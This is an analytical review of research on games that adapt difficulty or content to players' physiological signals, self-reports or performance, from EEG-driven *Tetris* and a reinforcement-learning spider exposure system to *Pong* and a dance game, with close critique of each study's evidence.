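Ewing and colleagues started from the theory that people try harder as a task gets harder, until success seems so unlikely that they give up. A player may therefore make little effort because the game is too easy or because it is far too hard. The game needs to speed up in the first case and slow down in the second, so the software can't choose the right change from a measure of effort alone. The researchers needed a second signal for how demanding the game was.

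The two signals came from EEG recordings of 20 people playing three-minute games of *Tetris* at three speeds. About 22 pieces fell in the easy game, 66 in the hard one and 217 in the excessive one, where players completed only about 3% of the possible rows. Each person played at each speed twice, once with coins as a reward for completing rows and once without.

Two frequency bands showed the patterns the researchers wanted. Theta power at the front of the head was highest in the hard game and fell in the excessive one. Players' ratings of their own motivation also peaked in the hard game, so the researchers took theta as a sign of effort. Upper alpha power, recorded farther back, fell steadily as the game sped up, and they took low alpha as a sign of high demand.

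The adaptive game then checked both signals every five seconds and compared them with a baseline that it had recorded while the player watched a relaxing video:

- If theta was far below the baseline and alpha far above it, the software inferred boredom and made the blocks fall faster.
- If both were far below the baseline, it inferred overload and made the blocks fall more slowly.
- Otherwise, it left the speed alone.

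"Far" meant a change of 100%, 150% or 200%, depending on the version. Power can't fall by more than 100%, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated larger decreases. They expected the 100% version to react most often, since it needed the smallest change, and the 200% version to react least often.

Ten people played all three versions for five minutes each. They also played a manual version in which they said "higher" or "lower" and an experimenter behind a screen changed the speed. Every game began at the slowest speed. The averages were as follows:

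| Version | Speed increases | Speed decreases | Difficulty (1 to 10) | Immersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200% trigger | 63.6 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 64.7 |
| 150% trigger | 41.7 | 56.6 | 2.4 | 65.5 |
| 100% trigger | 28.6 | 62.4 | 1.9 | 66.1 |
| Manual control | 9.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 73.9 |

If the manual setting reflects what players wanted, the 200% version was slightly too hard and the other two were too easy. Players generally raised the speed to a level they liked early on and then left it there, whereas the loops changed it throughout.

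Players felt most immersed when they controlled the speed themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten players, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or produced this one by chance. It also couldn't show why manual control might be better, because manual control also brought a different level of difficulty, far fewer changes, brief pauses while players spoke, and the satisfaction of being in charge, which can itself make a task more engaging. Ewing and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison would use a game that changes at random, or one that follows another person's signals.

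The 200% version made the most speed changes in total, although it was supposed to make the fewest. All three loops also averaged more than 90 changes per game, but a five-minute game contains only 60 five-second windows. The paper doesn't explain either result, so the difficulty levels are more reliable evidence of what the loops did than the number of speed changes.

### Why the overload signal may have been wrong

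The 100% version detected the most overload, which is hard to believe because its game was the easiest and spent most of its time near the slowest speed. Ewing and colleagues suggest that a moderate fall in both theta and alpha may not indicate overload. It could mean that the player was making little effort and processing little of what was on the screen. Perhaps only a much larger fall in alpha, like the one in the excessive game, indicates overload.

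If this interpretation is right, the loop made the problem worse by slowing the game for players who already had too little to do. That would probably have reduced their effort further and triggered another slowdown. The experiment didn't test this directly, since nobody asked players during the game whether they felt overloaded.

The validation study didn't test the rule the game eventually used. It averaged each signal over three minutes, while the game made decisions every five seconds. It compared one speed with another, while the game compared play with watching a relaxing video. It also used a narrow theta band chosen for each person, while the game used the same wider band for everyone.

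The software identified overload by checking whether a player's theta had fallen far below its resting level. In the validation study, theta was lower in the excessive game than in the hard one, but still slightly higher than in the easy game. That supports treating a drop in theta from hard to excessive play as a sign that someone has given up, but it doesn't show that an overloaded player's theta will fall far below its resting level.

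### Attempts to correct for drift

The simplest correction is to measure a personal baseline, as with the relaxing video, but a single measurement at the start can't correct for later changes. A game could measure the baseline again during breaks, although a player who has just finished a boss fight may not be at rest.

Researchers often rescale each person's data after the session. Cao and colleagues, for instance, subtracted each player's average from every reading and divided by how much that player's readings varied. This makes people easier to compare, but a live game can't use an average that includes readings it hasn't taken yet. It has to use recent readings, so a player who has been tense for ten minutes may start to look normal.

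Kunc and colleagues suggest studying how many recent days or months of personal data a system should use to stay calibrated. Old data may no longer fit the person, but a short recent period may contain too few examples. A game that someone plays for an hour a week would collect those examples slowly.

Another approach uses a second signal to adjust the thresholds for the first. Researchers tried this in a version of *Tetris* that changed speed according to the player's alpha power, a measure of brain activity. A camera estimated how pleasant the player's expression was before and after each change. If the expression became less pleasant, the software moved the threshold that had triggered the change, so that the next change of that kind would need a stronger brain signal. In principle, the software can use the player's reaction to correct its rule without asking the player any questions.

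In practice, the thresholds sometimes moved to values that the brain signal could never reach, and the adaptive game was no better than ordinary *Tetris*. The method also assumes that the second signal is right. If a player frowned in concentration after a welcome increase in speed, the software would treat the increase as a mistake.

### Three ways a proxy can fail

Suppose a horror game is meant to frighten the player and uses a heart rate of 100 beats per minute as its target. The display shows 100, but the player is not frightened. This could happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

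**The reading is noisy.** The sensor has slipped, and the player's heart is really beating 75 times a minute. Better hardware or a second sensor can reveal this. Noise is a common problem with skin conductance. Peeters and colleagues excluded 12 of their 53 volunteers because one of the two devices gave unusable signals. Among the rest, the average correlation between two devices on the same wrist was only 0.30, and for seven people it was negative. Two games using the same rule could therefore treat the same player differently because their sensors differ. Heart rate can be more dependable. In *Validation of the EmotiBit wearable sensor for heart-based measures*, a wearable measured heart rate reliably under mental workload, but its skin conductance values didn't match those of the reference device.

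**The reading is correct, but the game infers the wrong state from it.** A player's heart may be beating 100 times a minute because they are solving a hard puzzle or because they have just walked back from the kitchen. A more accurate sensor would give the same reading. The remedy is to test whether the signal separates the states the game has to tell apart, under the conditions in which the game will use it. The *Tetris* overload signal is probably an example of this error, since the EEG may have recorded a real change in the brain that the rule then matched to the wrong state.

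**The optimizer raises the reading without producing the state.** The software has learned that players' hearts speed up when they have to duck and jump, so it fills the game with low beams. The sensor is accurate, and heart rate may have been a good sign of fear in the original game, but it stopped being one once the software searched for whatever raised it.

None of the sensor-driven games described so far has a documented case of this third failure. Most follow written rules and couldn't have produced one. *Bug-Smasher* came close, because its predicted fun rose even when children preferred the fixed game, but the prediction came from a model of how the children played, not from a bodily sign of enjoyment.

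Testing a signal before the game is built offers little protection against the third failure. Even if a validation study shows that heart rate tracks fear in the scenes its designers included, it may not do so in scenes that an optimizer later selects because they raise heart rate. To find out, researchers would have to keep asking players how they feel while the software is adapting, and check whether their answers still change with heart rate.

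## Can a learning system find out what moves a particular player?

A learning system can probably find out what moves a particular player, but the best evidence comes from one small laboratory study. In *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024), software changed a virtual spider while a sensor measured the sweat on a person's palm. The researchers gave the software a target level of anxiety and left it to find the changes that would bring each person to that level. People also rated their own distress throughout, so the researchers could compare the sensor readings with those ratings.

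The software got much closer to a high target than written rules did. However, the software had only a few minutes to learn about each person, and the rules may have been unable to produce the most frightening spiders.

### A spider with 486 versions

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues built the system with exposure therapy in mind. Therapists who use virtual reality often choose each patient's spider by hand, which takes time and technical skill. Automatic versions usually follow the same rules for everyone, although people fear different things about spiders. The researchers wanted a therapist to be able to specify an anxiety level and let the software choose the spider.

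They gave the spider six attributes, based on an earlier survey of 194 people who were afraid of spiders:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Locomotion | standing, walking, jumping |
| Amount of movement | slight, moderate, too much |
| Closeness | far away, in the middle, very close |
| Size | small, medium, large |
| Hair | without, with |
| Color | gray, red, black |

Five attributes with three values and one with two make 486 possible spiders. Every 20 seconds, the software could move one attribute up or down by one step. It couldn't dim the lights or add a second spider, so it could only discover which of the designers' six attributes affected the player.

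The software estimated anxiety from the skin conductance level, the slowly changing part of the signal, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 10. Zero was the person's lowest reading in a calm virtual landscape. Ten was 20 microsiemens for everyone. The researchers assumed this maximum because finding each person's real one would have meant startling them.

This assumption makes the same target harder for some people than for others. For a person whose lowest reading is 4 microsiemens, a target of 7 means 15.2 microsiemens. If their reading never goes above 12, they can't reach that target, however frightened they are.

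### One learning step

The software used tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an entry for every change it could make to every spider. Each entry estimates the reward that will follow, including rewards from later changes. After each change, the software updates the entry it used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the new spider − old estimate)

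The learning rate, α, sets how much one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The software usually makes the change with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picks one at random in case another change works better.

The reward was 1 when the person's anxiety matched the target, and it fell toward −1 along a bell curve as the two moved apart. In an example adapted from the researchers' logs, the target was 7. A small, red, hairless spider that walked around at a middle distance produced an anxiety level of 4 and a reward of 0.47. The software then made the spider move more, which raised anxiety to 6 and the reward to 0.93. Finally, it made the spider jump, which raised anxiety to 7 and the reward to 1.

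The paper doesn't give the values of α and γ, so suppose they are 0.5 and 0.9, and that every estimate starts at 0. The estimate for increasing the movement becomes:

0 + 0.5 × (0.93 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.465

The estimate for the jump becomes 0.5 in the same way. If the software later returns to the first spider and increases the movement again, with the same result, the update is:

0.465 + 0.5 × (0.93 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.465) ≈ 0.92

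The second update is larger than it would otherwise be because it includes the value of the jump. The software now rates the extra movement highly partly because making the spider jump afterwards is worthwhile.

The reward depends only on the sensor reading, so the software can get the same reward when a player finds a jumping spider funny as when a player is afraid. The reward also changes little near the target. In the example, missing the target by one point lowered the reward by only 0.07, so the software got little information about which of two fairly good spiders was better.

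### How much could it learn in 280 seconds?

The researchers first checked whether their virtual spiders had any effect. They put 23 people in a relaxing landscape for seven minutes, then in a morgue full of spiders and eerie sounds for another seven. People reported more distress in the morgue, and their heart rate variability changed, though the morgue itself may have contributed.

The main study had 22 participants aged 18 to 35. The researchers weren't qualified therapists, so they excluded anyone with arachnophobia. Each participant had two spider sessions of 280 seconds, one run by the learning software and one by written rules. The researchers balanced the order across participants. Before each session, participants spent two minutes in the calm landscape. Every session began with the mildest spider, which was small, gray and hairless and stood far away. The target was 3 for the first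 140 seconds and 7 for the rest.

The software could make about 14 changes in a session at one every 20 seconds, or seven for each target. The researchers say it starts by acting at random, and they don't mention training it on earlier or simulated participants. The table has about 3,700 entries, counting only changes that stay within the allowed values, and one session could fill in less than half a percent of them.

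A table of this kind also doesn't generalize. If the software finds that bringing a small gray spider closer makes someone anxious, its entry for bringing a large gray spider closer stays the same. Most changes lead to a spider the person hasn't seen, and the software has no estimates for it. It can use what it has learned only when it returns to an earlier spider.

Changing the target halfway through also caused a difficulty, because the software's description of its situation included the spider's attributes but not the target. Its estimates from the first half could therefore be wrong in the second. A change to the spider that brought anxiety to 3 earned the full reward before the switch and much less afterwards.

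The signal may also have been too slow. Arousal took about 35 seconds to peak in Parnandi and Gutierrez-Osuna's racing game. If people responded as slowly to the spiders, the software would have attributed part of each change's effect to the next change. The researchers in the spider study chose an interval of 20 seconds between changes after a pilot with three people, as a compromise between keeping participants from getting bored and giving skin conductance time to respond.

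The software could still have raised anxiety without learning much. Every attribute started at its lowest value, so the first change could only make the spider more frightening, and random changes would tend to move the attributes toward the middle of their ranges. A version that changed the spider at random would have shown how much the learning added, but the main experiment compared only the learning software and the rules.

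### The learning system against written rules

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues squared the gap between each reading and the target, then averaged the results, so lower numbers are better and large misses count heavily. They did the same with people's distress ratings, which ran from 0 to 100, using targets of 30 and 70.

| Measure | Learning system | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance error, low target | 3.31 | 2.63 |
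| Skin conductance error, high target | 6.82 | 22.34 |
| Reported distress error, low target | 367 | 273 |
| Reported distress error, high target | 891 | 1,538 |
| Anxiety questionnaire after the sessions (20 to 80) | 57.26 | 46.2 |

The two methods did about equally well at the low target. At the high target, the learning system was significantly closer on both measures, and the questionnaire also showed significantly more anxiety.

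The square root of each error is roughly the typical miss. At the high target, the learning system missed by about 2.6 points out of 10 and the rules by about 4.7. Even with the learning system, average anxiety in that half of the session fell short of the target, rising only from about 4 to 6, though some people reached 7.

The learning system's advantage was smaller in the distress ratings, where it typically missed by about 30 points out of 100 and the rules missed by about 39. Distress rose by 22 points between the two halves with the learning system and by 15 with the rules, but the difference wasn't significant. A system that optimizes skin conductance might well improve that signal more than the feeling behind it, although noisy ratings could have produced the same pattern.

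Of the 22 participants, 19 found the learning system's version more stressful, 17 found it more exciting, and 15 found the rule-based version more pleasant. *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025), a shorter account of the same experiment, attributes the learning system's advantage to better personalization, but the result could also have a simpler explanation.

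### A rival that may have been too mild

The researchers adapted their rules from a spider system that Kritikos and colleagues published in 2021. The rules subtract the target anxiety level from the person's current level and divide by 10. A more negative result calls for a more frightening spider. The software then changes one attribute, chosen at random from those the rules would change. The original system could change several at once, but the researchers limited both methods to one change at a time for safety and to make the effects easier to measure.

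When the target is 7, the lowest possible result is −0.7, for someone with no measured anxiety. But the paper's printed thresholds call for a jumping or very close spider only below −0.7, and for a large or black one only below −0.8. If the software followed those thresholds, the rules could never have called for any of these features.

The printed rules produce the same spider for a target of 7 and a reading of 2 or 3 as for a target of 3 and a reading of 1. In both cases it has hair and the middle value of everything else. This overlap would explain why average skin conductance changed so little between the two halves of the rule-based sessions.

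The software may not have worked this way, because in the paper's example the rules produce a jumping spider at a reading of 5, which the thresholds don't allow. If the thresholds are correct, the learning system could use more frightening spiders than the rules could, so it could have outperformed them without learning anything about the person.

### Does each person have a different spider?

The researchers had a second argument for personalization. They found the spider that produced each person's highest reading and grouped these spiders by their attributes, which gave eight clusters of one to four people each. One cluster centered on a small, hairless, red spider that jumped and moved a lot, and another on a large, hairy, gray one that jumped very close to the person but otherwise moved little.

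The central spider jumps in six of the eight clusters, and those six include 19 of the 22 participants, so a single rule that made the spider jump might have worked for most of them. The printed thresholds would have ruled out jumping, among other features.

The clusters are weak evidence that people differed. Each person saw at most about 28 of the 486 spiders, so the one with the highest reading was only the most effective of those they saw. Readings also tended to be higher in the second half of a session. The peak was attributed to whichever spider was on the screen at the time, even if the reading was still rising from an earlier change.

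The researchers also report that people reacted most to spiders from their own cluster, but this was bound to happen because people had been assigned to clusters by their highest readings. In one group, the average reading was 7.5 for spiders from the group's own cluster and no more than 4.5 for those from any other cluster.

People's own accounts are better evidence that they differ in what scares them. When the researchers asked people which features of insects or bugs scared them, 13 mentioned movement, eight size and five hairiness. To test whether the software had found such differences, researchers could bring people back and show each person their own most frightening spider and someone else's, in random order.

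*Beyond Asking* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar control, in which software adapted a game level to profiles of five bots with different levels of skill. Four bots survived when the software used the profile it had inferred from their play, three survived when the level was simply made easier, and none survived when the software used a mismatched profile. Each combination was run only once, so the numbers are rough, but the mismatched profile helps distinguish the effect of knowing the player from the effect of giving every player an easier game. The spider study needed the same comparison to distinguish finding a person's particular fear from making the spider scarier for everyone.

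The experiment didn't measure whether the system helps patients. The experimenters chose the targets of 3 and 7 to represent a therapist's decisions. They expect people with arachnophobia to react more strongly, which could make adaptation easier, but those people might also look away from the spider. The software made only small changes and was designed to stop if someone reached maximum anxiety.

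### Learning from a model of players

The spider project was first tested on simulated people because of the pandemic. In *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy Using Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)*, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2021) report that their system adapted to these artificial subjects faster than search-based methods did. The 2026 review by Lopes and colleagues mentions only this earlier evaluation and leaves the project out of its 23 studies because it lacked human players, although Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues had posted their study with human players in September 2024.

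Simulation lets a system try far more options than a person would sit through. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) used it to design tracks for the rally game *Solid Rally*. They gave their software a target arousal trace, such as arousal that rises throughout the race, and it looked for a track that would produce it.

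More than 100 people had already played the game and recorded how their arousal rose and fell. For each new track, a computer-controlled car drove three laps. Every three seconds, the software described the race with 29 numbers, including speed, score and distance from opponents. It then found the most similar moments in the human recordings and predicted from them whether arousal would rise or fall. The reward was the negative of the area between the predicted and target traces, so the reward was higher when they matched more closely.

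The software built tracks piece by piece. Each time, it took a partial track from its archive, added a piece and saved the result if it was a new kind of track or scored better than a similar one. The search method came from *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021), which used it to train computer players to score well while imitating human arousal.

The researchers divided the players into beginners and two groups of experts, whose recorded arousal followed different patterns. They measured how often the predicted change in arousal went in the same direction as the target:

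| Player group | Rising target, random tracks | Rising target, learned tracks | Falling target, random tracks | Falling target, learned tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 58.0% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 96.2% |
| Excited experts | 50.7% | 75.9% | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| Unexcited experts | 89.8% | 97.4% | 35.8% | 53.4% |

The learned tracks did better in every case. But some of the highest scores are largely due to the arousal model, since even random tracks reached nearly 90% for the two groups of experts on their easier targets. The researchers also tested an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best tracks. The learning system did significantly better than this search in four of 12 comparisons.

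The excited experts' recorded arousal generally rose during the race, yet lowering it was the easiest task for the model. Barthet and colleagues suggest this was partly because the computer driver, which drove about as well as a beginner, couldn't reproduce the races that experts would have had.

The driver may also have affected which track features the software learned to use. Tracks for rising arousal had an average of 5.1 loops and bridges, compared with 3.8 on tracks for falling arousal. The researchers think these pieces made the driver crash or leave the road more often, which could have raised predicted arousal. The driver accelerated constantly and ignored the cars around it, so a human might have avoided many of those crashes. In that case, the software would have learned to raise predicted arousal by causing mistakes that real players don't make.

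No one drove the new tracks, and Barthet and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether people would respond as predicted. All the recordings came from one track layout. The system also learned about types of player, so it couldn't identify what moves one particular person.

### Learning from one rating

Asking players is slower than reading a sensor, but it avoids having to infer a feeling from sweat. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Virtual Reality Exergames through Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation* (Huber, Mertes and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze game whose players rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. It is the only deep reinforcement learning system in the Lopes review. The target rating was 3, and the software lost one point of reward for each point a rating was away from it. The researchers also recorded heart rate, but only to evaluate the game.

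The software built each maze by connecting some of eight rooms, which contained exercises to prevent back pain. It first trained with a simulated player that took random paths and added up the effort of each exercise. The 19 students then played two mazes each, so the software received only one rating from a real player before it built the second maze, which tested whether it had adapted.

Thirteen students found the first maze too easy or too hard. Their average rating rose from 1.69 to 2.46. To calculate these averages, the researchers reversed the scores of those who found the maze too hard, so that both groups started below 3. Among the six students who had given the first maze a 3, the average fell to 2, so the software made the game too easy for people who had been satisfied. Huber and colleagues suggest that the simulated player should have allowed for people getting used to the game.

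The improvement among the 13 is hard to interpret because everyone played the adaptive version. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one next time, even if nothing important has changed. Some mazes took up to ten minutes, which left little time to learn from each player, and the researchers recommend shorter ones.

Some students also misunderstood the ratings, thinking a 5 meant that they liked the maze, and a supervisor had to correct them. Otherwise, the software would have recorded that they found the maze much too hard. Even a correct 3 shows only that the player found the maze moderately difficult, and the researchers assumed that this was what the player wanted.

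### Newer systems and the choice of target

Newer work hasn't yet provided a stronger test. ICT Health's *VR system personalizes treatment for arachnophobia* (March 2026) describes VRSpi, a prototype from Graz University of Technology that adjusts spider exposure to a patient's measured stress. Hand-written rules can do that too, and the report doesn't describe a system that learns from each patient. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (September 2026) notes that language models give a game more ways to interpret a player's behavior and propose changes, but the game still determines which changes are possible.

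The spider study therefore remains the clearest case of software that learns from a bodily signal while a person is present. It shows that such software can push people's skin conductance toward a target and raise the distress they report. The software may also have begun to learn which settings worked on particular people, but a few settings that frighten most people more could explain much of the result.

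The experimenters, not the software, set the two target anxiety levels, just as Barthet and colleagues chose the arousal traces and Huber and colleagues chose the middle rating. If someone had found an anxiety level of 5 to be enough, the spider software would still have received a higher reward for raising it to 7.

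## Does moving the measured state give the player a better game?

Sometimes it does, but the sensor may contribute little to the improvement. Games that respond to players' emotions often get better ratings than games that don't adapt. Only a few studies have compared emotion-responsive games with games that adapt to the player's score, and their results are mixed.

A game can also change a player's measured state without improving the experience. Croissant's doctoral thesis, *Affective Systems* (2024), describes a study in which Negini and colleagues adapted a game to the skin conductance of 16 players. Compared with a non-adaptive version, the game changed players' arousal as intended but didn't significantly change how they rated the experience.

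The thesis also reports that, of the 26 controlled studies in the review by Croissant and colleagues, 17 found a positive effect and one found a significantly negative effect. But half of the studies had 24 participants or fewer, and most compared the emotion-sensing game with one that didn't adapt at all. Only four included a game that adapted to performance. Emotion sensing did better in one of these, made no difference in two and did slightly worse in the other.

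### Why a fixed game is a weak comparison

An emotion-sensing game usually differs from a fixed game in several ways. It changes during play, it often responds to the player's score as well as the sensor readings, and players may expect it to suit them. Any of these differences could make it more enjoyable.

Suppose players rate a fixed game 5 out of 10. Adapting the game to their in-game scores adds 1 point to the rating, believing that it responds to them adds 0.5, and using their heart rate adds 0.2. A researcher who compares the full system with the fixed game will find an improvement of 1.7 points, although the sensor contributed only 0.2. To measure the sensor's contribution, the researcher needs a second game that adapts to in-game scores and that players also believe is measuring their heart rate.

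### Five ways to set the difficulty of *Pong*

Darzi, McCrea and Novak (2021), in *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, came close to this design. Fifty students played *Pong* against the computer for 18 minutes, moving the paddle by tilting a device with one arm. Every two minutes the game paused, and they reported whether they wanted a faster or slower ball and larger or smaller paddles. The game then raised, lowered or kept each setting, using one of five methods:

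- **Manual:** it made the changes the player had asked for.
- **Random:** it chose each change by chance.
- **Performance:** it used the current settings and the gap between the player's score and the computer's.
- **Performance and personality:** it also used answers to four personality questionnaires.
- **All data:** it could also draw on brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, skin temperature and eye measurements.

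Ten people played with each of the five methods. Everyone wore the sensors and filled out the questionnaires, and the researchers didn't tell players which method their game used. All the groups therefore had similar reasons to expect a responsive game.

The researchers then counted how often each method made the change the player wanted:

| Method | Ball speed | Paddle size |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100% | 100% |
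| All data | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Performance | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Performance and personality | 43.7% | 33.5% |
| Random | 32.5% | 41.2% |

The all-data method was the most accurate automatic method, but the five groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment, flow (absorption in the game), effort or sense of competence.

One possible reason is that the gain in accuracy was small. The percentages are consistent with 80 decisions per group, or eight changes for each of ten people. If so, the all-data method matched players' wishes about ball speed 50 times and the performance method 43 times. For paddle size, the numbers were 44 and 37. A difference of seven decisions between groups of ten could easily arise by chance. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, players didn't reliably notice accuracy differences below 10 percentage points.

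The all-data method also used personality, so the closest test of the sensors is to compare it with the method that used performance and personality. The two methods differed by about 20 points on both settings, and players still didn't report a better experience.

Another possible explanation is that these settings matter little to enjoyment, or that the experiment was too small to show that they do. Players in the manual group got every change they asked for, but they didn't enjoy the game significantly more than players whose settings changed at random. Croissant calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than the typical spread between players. Darzi and colleagues had planned a larger sample, but the pandemic interrupted data collection.

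The study shows that reading players' wishes more accurately need not produce a noticeably better game. Darzi and colleagues conclude that their results don't support using physiological sensors in practical exercise games, since the equipment is expensive and inconvenient. But the study doesn't show that sensors are useless. They might help more in a game that reacts within seconds than in one that makes small changes every two minutes.

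### More pressure, and more enjoyment when the game guessed right

The only significant difference between groups was that the all-data players felt more pressure than the random group (P = .04). This is weak evidence of harm because the study had five methods, which make ten pairs, and five outcomes, so comparing every pair on every outcome would take 50 tests. If the methods had no effect, we would expect two or three of those tests to be significant at the .05 level by chance.

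The difference may still be real. The all-data method made the game harder than the random method did, and Darzi and colleagues think this explains the pressure. If so, the pressure came from the difficulty the software chose, which a game without sensors could also have chosen.

Among the 40 players with automatic methods, those whose ball speed more often changed the way they wanted tended to report more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more pressure (0.43). How often paddle size changed the way they wanted was unrelated to either. Darzi and colleagues take the link with enjoyment as support for developing better adaptation. But some players, such as those who improve steadily and keep asking for a faster ball, may be both easier to predict and more likely to enjoy *Pong*.

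### From 84.1% to about 60%

The methods had looked much better before anyone used them in a live game. In *Classification of Multiple Psychological Dimensions in Computer Game Players* (Darzi, Wondra and colleagues, 2019), 30 students played *Pong* at nine combinations of ball speed and paddle size. After the session, the software predicted which changes players had asked for, but it did not adapt the game. With all the data, its predictions were right 84.1% of the time.

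The live game used six ball speeds and four paddle sizes, so it often put players in situations that the software had not learned from. The researchers think this was the main reason accuracy fell. The software may also have learned patterns specific to the first 30 students, because it selected from 64 measurements based on only 270 periods of play.

Darzi and colleagues later combined the data from both studies and trained new models. This time, models using only performance data predicted players' wishes about ball speed correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for models using all the data. Adding the sensor and questionnaire data still helped with paddle size, raising accuracy from 55.8% to 61.7%.

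Even these numbers look better than they are. Players in the two studies gave 720 answers about paddle size, and in 368 of them they wanted no change. A program that always left the paddle alone would have been right 51% of the time without measuring anything.

### Liu and other comparisons with performance

The best-known favorable result comes from Liu and colleagues (2009), who adjusted difficulty to players' anxiety. They estimated anxiety from heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, using a model developed in an earlier experiment. Nine people played both this version and one that adapted to performance. Darzi and colleagues point out that players' ratings differed significantly between the two versions when given during the game, but not when given at the end of the session. Players also described less anxiety in answers to open questions.

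Ratings during play could well be more sensitive, since a single rating at the end has to cover a whole session. Each player also served as their own comparison, which makes nine players more informative than two separate groups of that size. But more measures mean more chances of finding a difference. Croissant notes that Liu and colleagues ran some analyses they had not justified in advance, and judges that this creates some risk of selective reporting.

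Xu and colleagues also found an advantage. Players of their exercise game were more engaged when difficulty followed physiological signals than when it followed performance. The game had only three levels of difficulty, so one decision could make it much easier or harder. That could make both good and bad decisions more noticeable than they were in *Pong*.

Rosa and colleagues (2021) inferred boredom and frustration from the skin conductance of 36 people and adapted their game in response. Neither flow nor performance improved compared with a version that adapted to performance or one that didn't adapt. Croissant rates the study as having a high risk of bias, partly because the researchers didn't set out a clear analysis plan. They also didn't address whether the order in which people played the versions affected the results. Practice on the first version could have hidden a real difference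 or created a false one.

The slightly negative result came from Alves and colleagues, who measured heart rate and EEG in 21 players. Croissant found inconsistent numbers for the same effect in their paper, so the result is weak evidence that emotion sensing makes games worse.

Stein and colleagues (2018) used an EEG headset in a multiplayer shooter and adjusted the difficulty when a player's excitement fell. Croissant records a small improvement in excitement and enjoyment over a game that didn't adapt in this study of 24 people. Stein and colleagues also report an advantage over a version that used a simple rule to decide when to adjust the difficulty. This comparison is useful because it tests whether EEG readings are a better guide to when to intervene.

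However, the headset's excitement score both triggered the changes and served as one of the outcomes, and the players' own ratings came from a single question about enjoyment.

Fisher and Kulshreshth (2024) had each person play four versions of a first-person shooter, one with fixed difficulty and three that adjusted difficulty based on performance, emotional responses, or both. No method was clearly best, and none clearly improved on the fixed game. Performance-based adaptation can therefore fail too, and when it does, matching it is little evidence that emotion sensing helps.

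### Better feelings without a sensor

Croissant improved players' reported feelings using only telemetry. The experiment used *The Flow Experience*, an arcade game in which the player dodges, blocks or dashes through an enemy's attacks. Before and after each level, players marked their valence and arousal on a grid with seven steps in each direction.

In the first experiment, 161 people played while Croissant varied the speed of the attacks, the tempo of the music or the timing of the enemy's actions. Only attack speed had a clear effect on valence. Players who blocked often and rarely died did best with medium-speed attacks, while the others did best with slow ones.

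Croissant turned this into a rule for a second experiment:

speed multiplier = −0.34 + 0.034 × number of blocks − 0.117 × number of deaths

The game kept the multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5. A player with 40 blocks and no deaths would face attacks at about normal speed (1.02). After three deaths, the multiplier would fall to 0.67.

Croissant assigned players at random to this version, one with a preset speed for each level, or one that always ran at normal speed. Among the 158 people who finished, valence rose by an average of 0.50 points per level with the adaptive rule. It fell by 0.09 with preset speeds and by 0.38 at normal speed. Arousal didn't differ between versions. Players didn't know that other versions existed, so they had little reason to favor the adaptive one.

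This is stronger evidence than most of the sensor studies offer, because the sample was larger and players reported the outcome themselves. But 87 of the 245 people who started didn't finish, and they might have had a different experience. The adaptive rule may also have helped mainly by making the game easier. A player who never died needed about 25 blocks before the attacks rose above half speed.

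The preset version partly tests whether adapting to each player mattered. It ran at half speed in two of the three levels, yet players' valence rose more with the adaptive rule. A version that stayed at half speed throughout would have been a better test.

The software didn't measure emotion while people played. Croissant had asked an earlier group how they felt, found which in-game actions went with better feelings, and built those findings into the rule. A sensor is useful to a designer who wants to improve players' mood only if it improves mood more than this method, which works without one.

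### The 2026 dance game

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop*, report one of the newest favorable results. Their game shows dance moves for the player to copy. A camera compares the player's movements with the model's and reads facial expressions, while a wrist sensor measures the pulse. The software turns its estimates of seven emotions into a single judgment of whether the player's state is unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. It then combines this with performance to decide what to do:

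| Player's state | Poor | Below average | Average | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | Easier | Easier | Easier | Same | Same |
| Neutral | Easier | Easier | Same | Same | Harder |
| Pleasant | Easier | Same | Same | Harder | Harder |

The game becomes easier by accepting less exact movements and slowing the music. It never becomes harder for someone who seems unhappy, because the software can't distinguish frustration from boredom. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a frustrated player might quit at once if the game became harder, while a bored one would lose interest more slowly, leaving time to correct the mistake.

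Twenty people played for up to 15 minutes, ten with this system and ten at a fixed difficulty. The results, all statistically significant, favored the adaptive game:

| Measure | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is better) | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| Positive mood | 34.6 | 28.5 |
| Negative mood | 14.3 | 21.7 |
| Usability | 80.5 | 69.8 |
| Correct movements | 82.5% | 74.8% |
| Minutes played | 15.0 | 13.5 |

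Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the advantage to the emotion sensing, because the fixed game had no adaptation. A game without emotion sensing could use the neutral row of their decision table for everyone, and it would make the same choice as the emotion-sensing game in 11 of the 15 situations. The experiment can't show whether the different choices in the other four made any difference.

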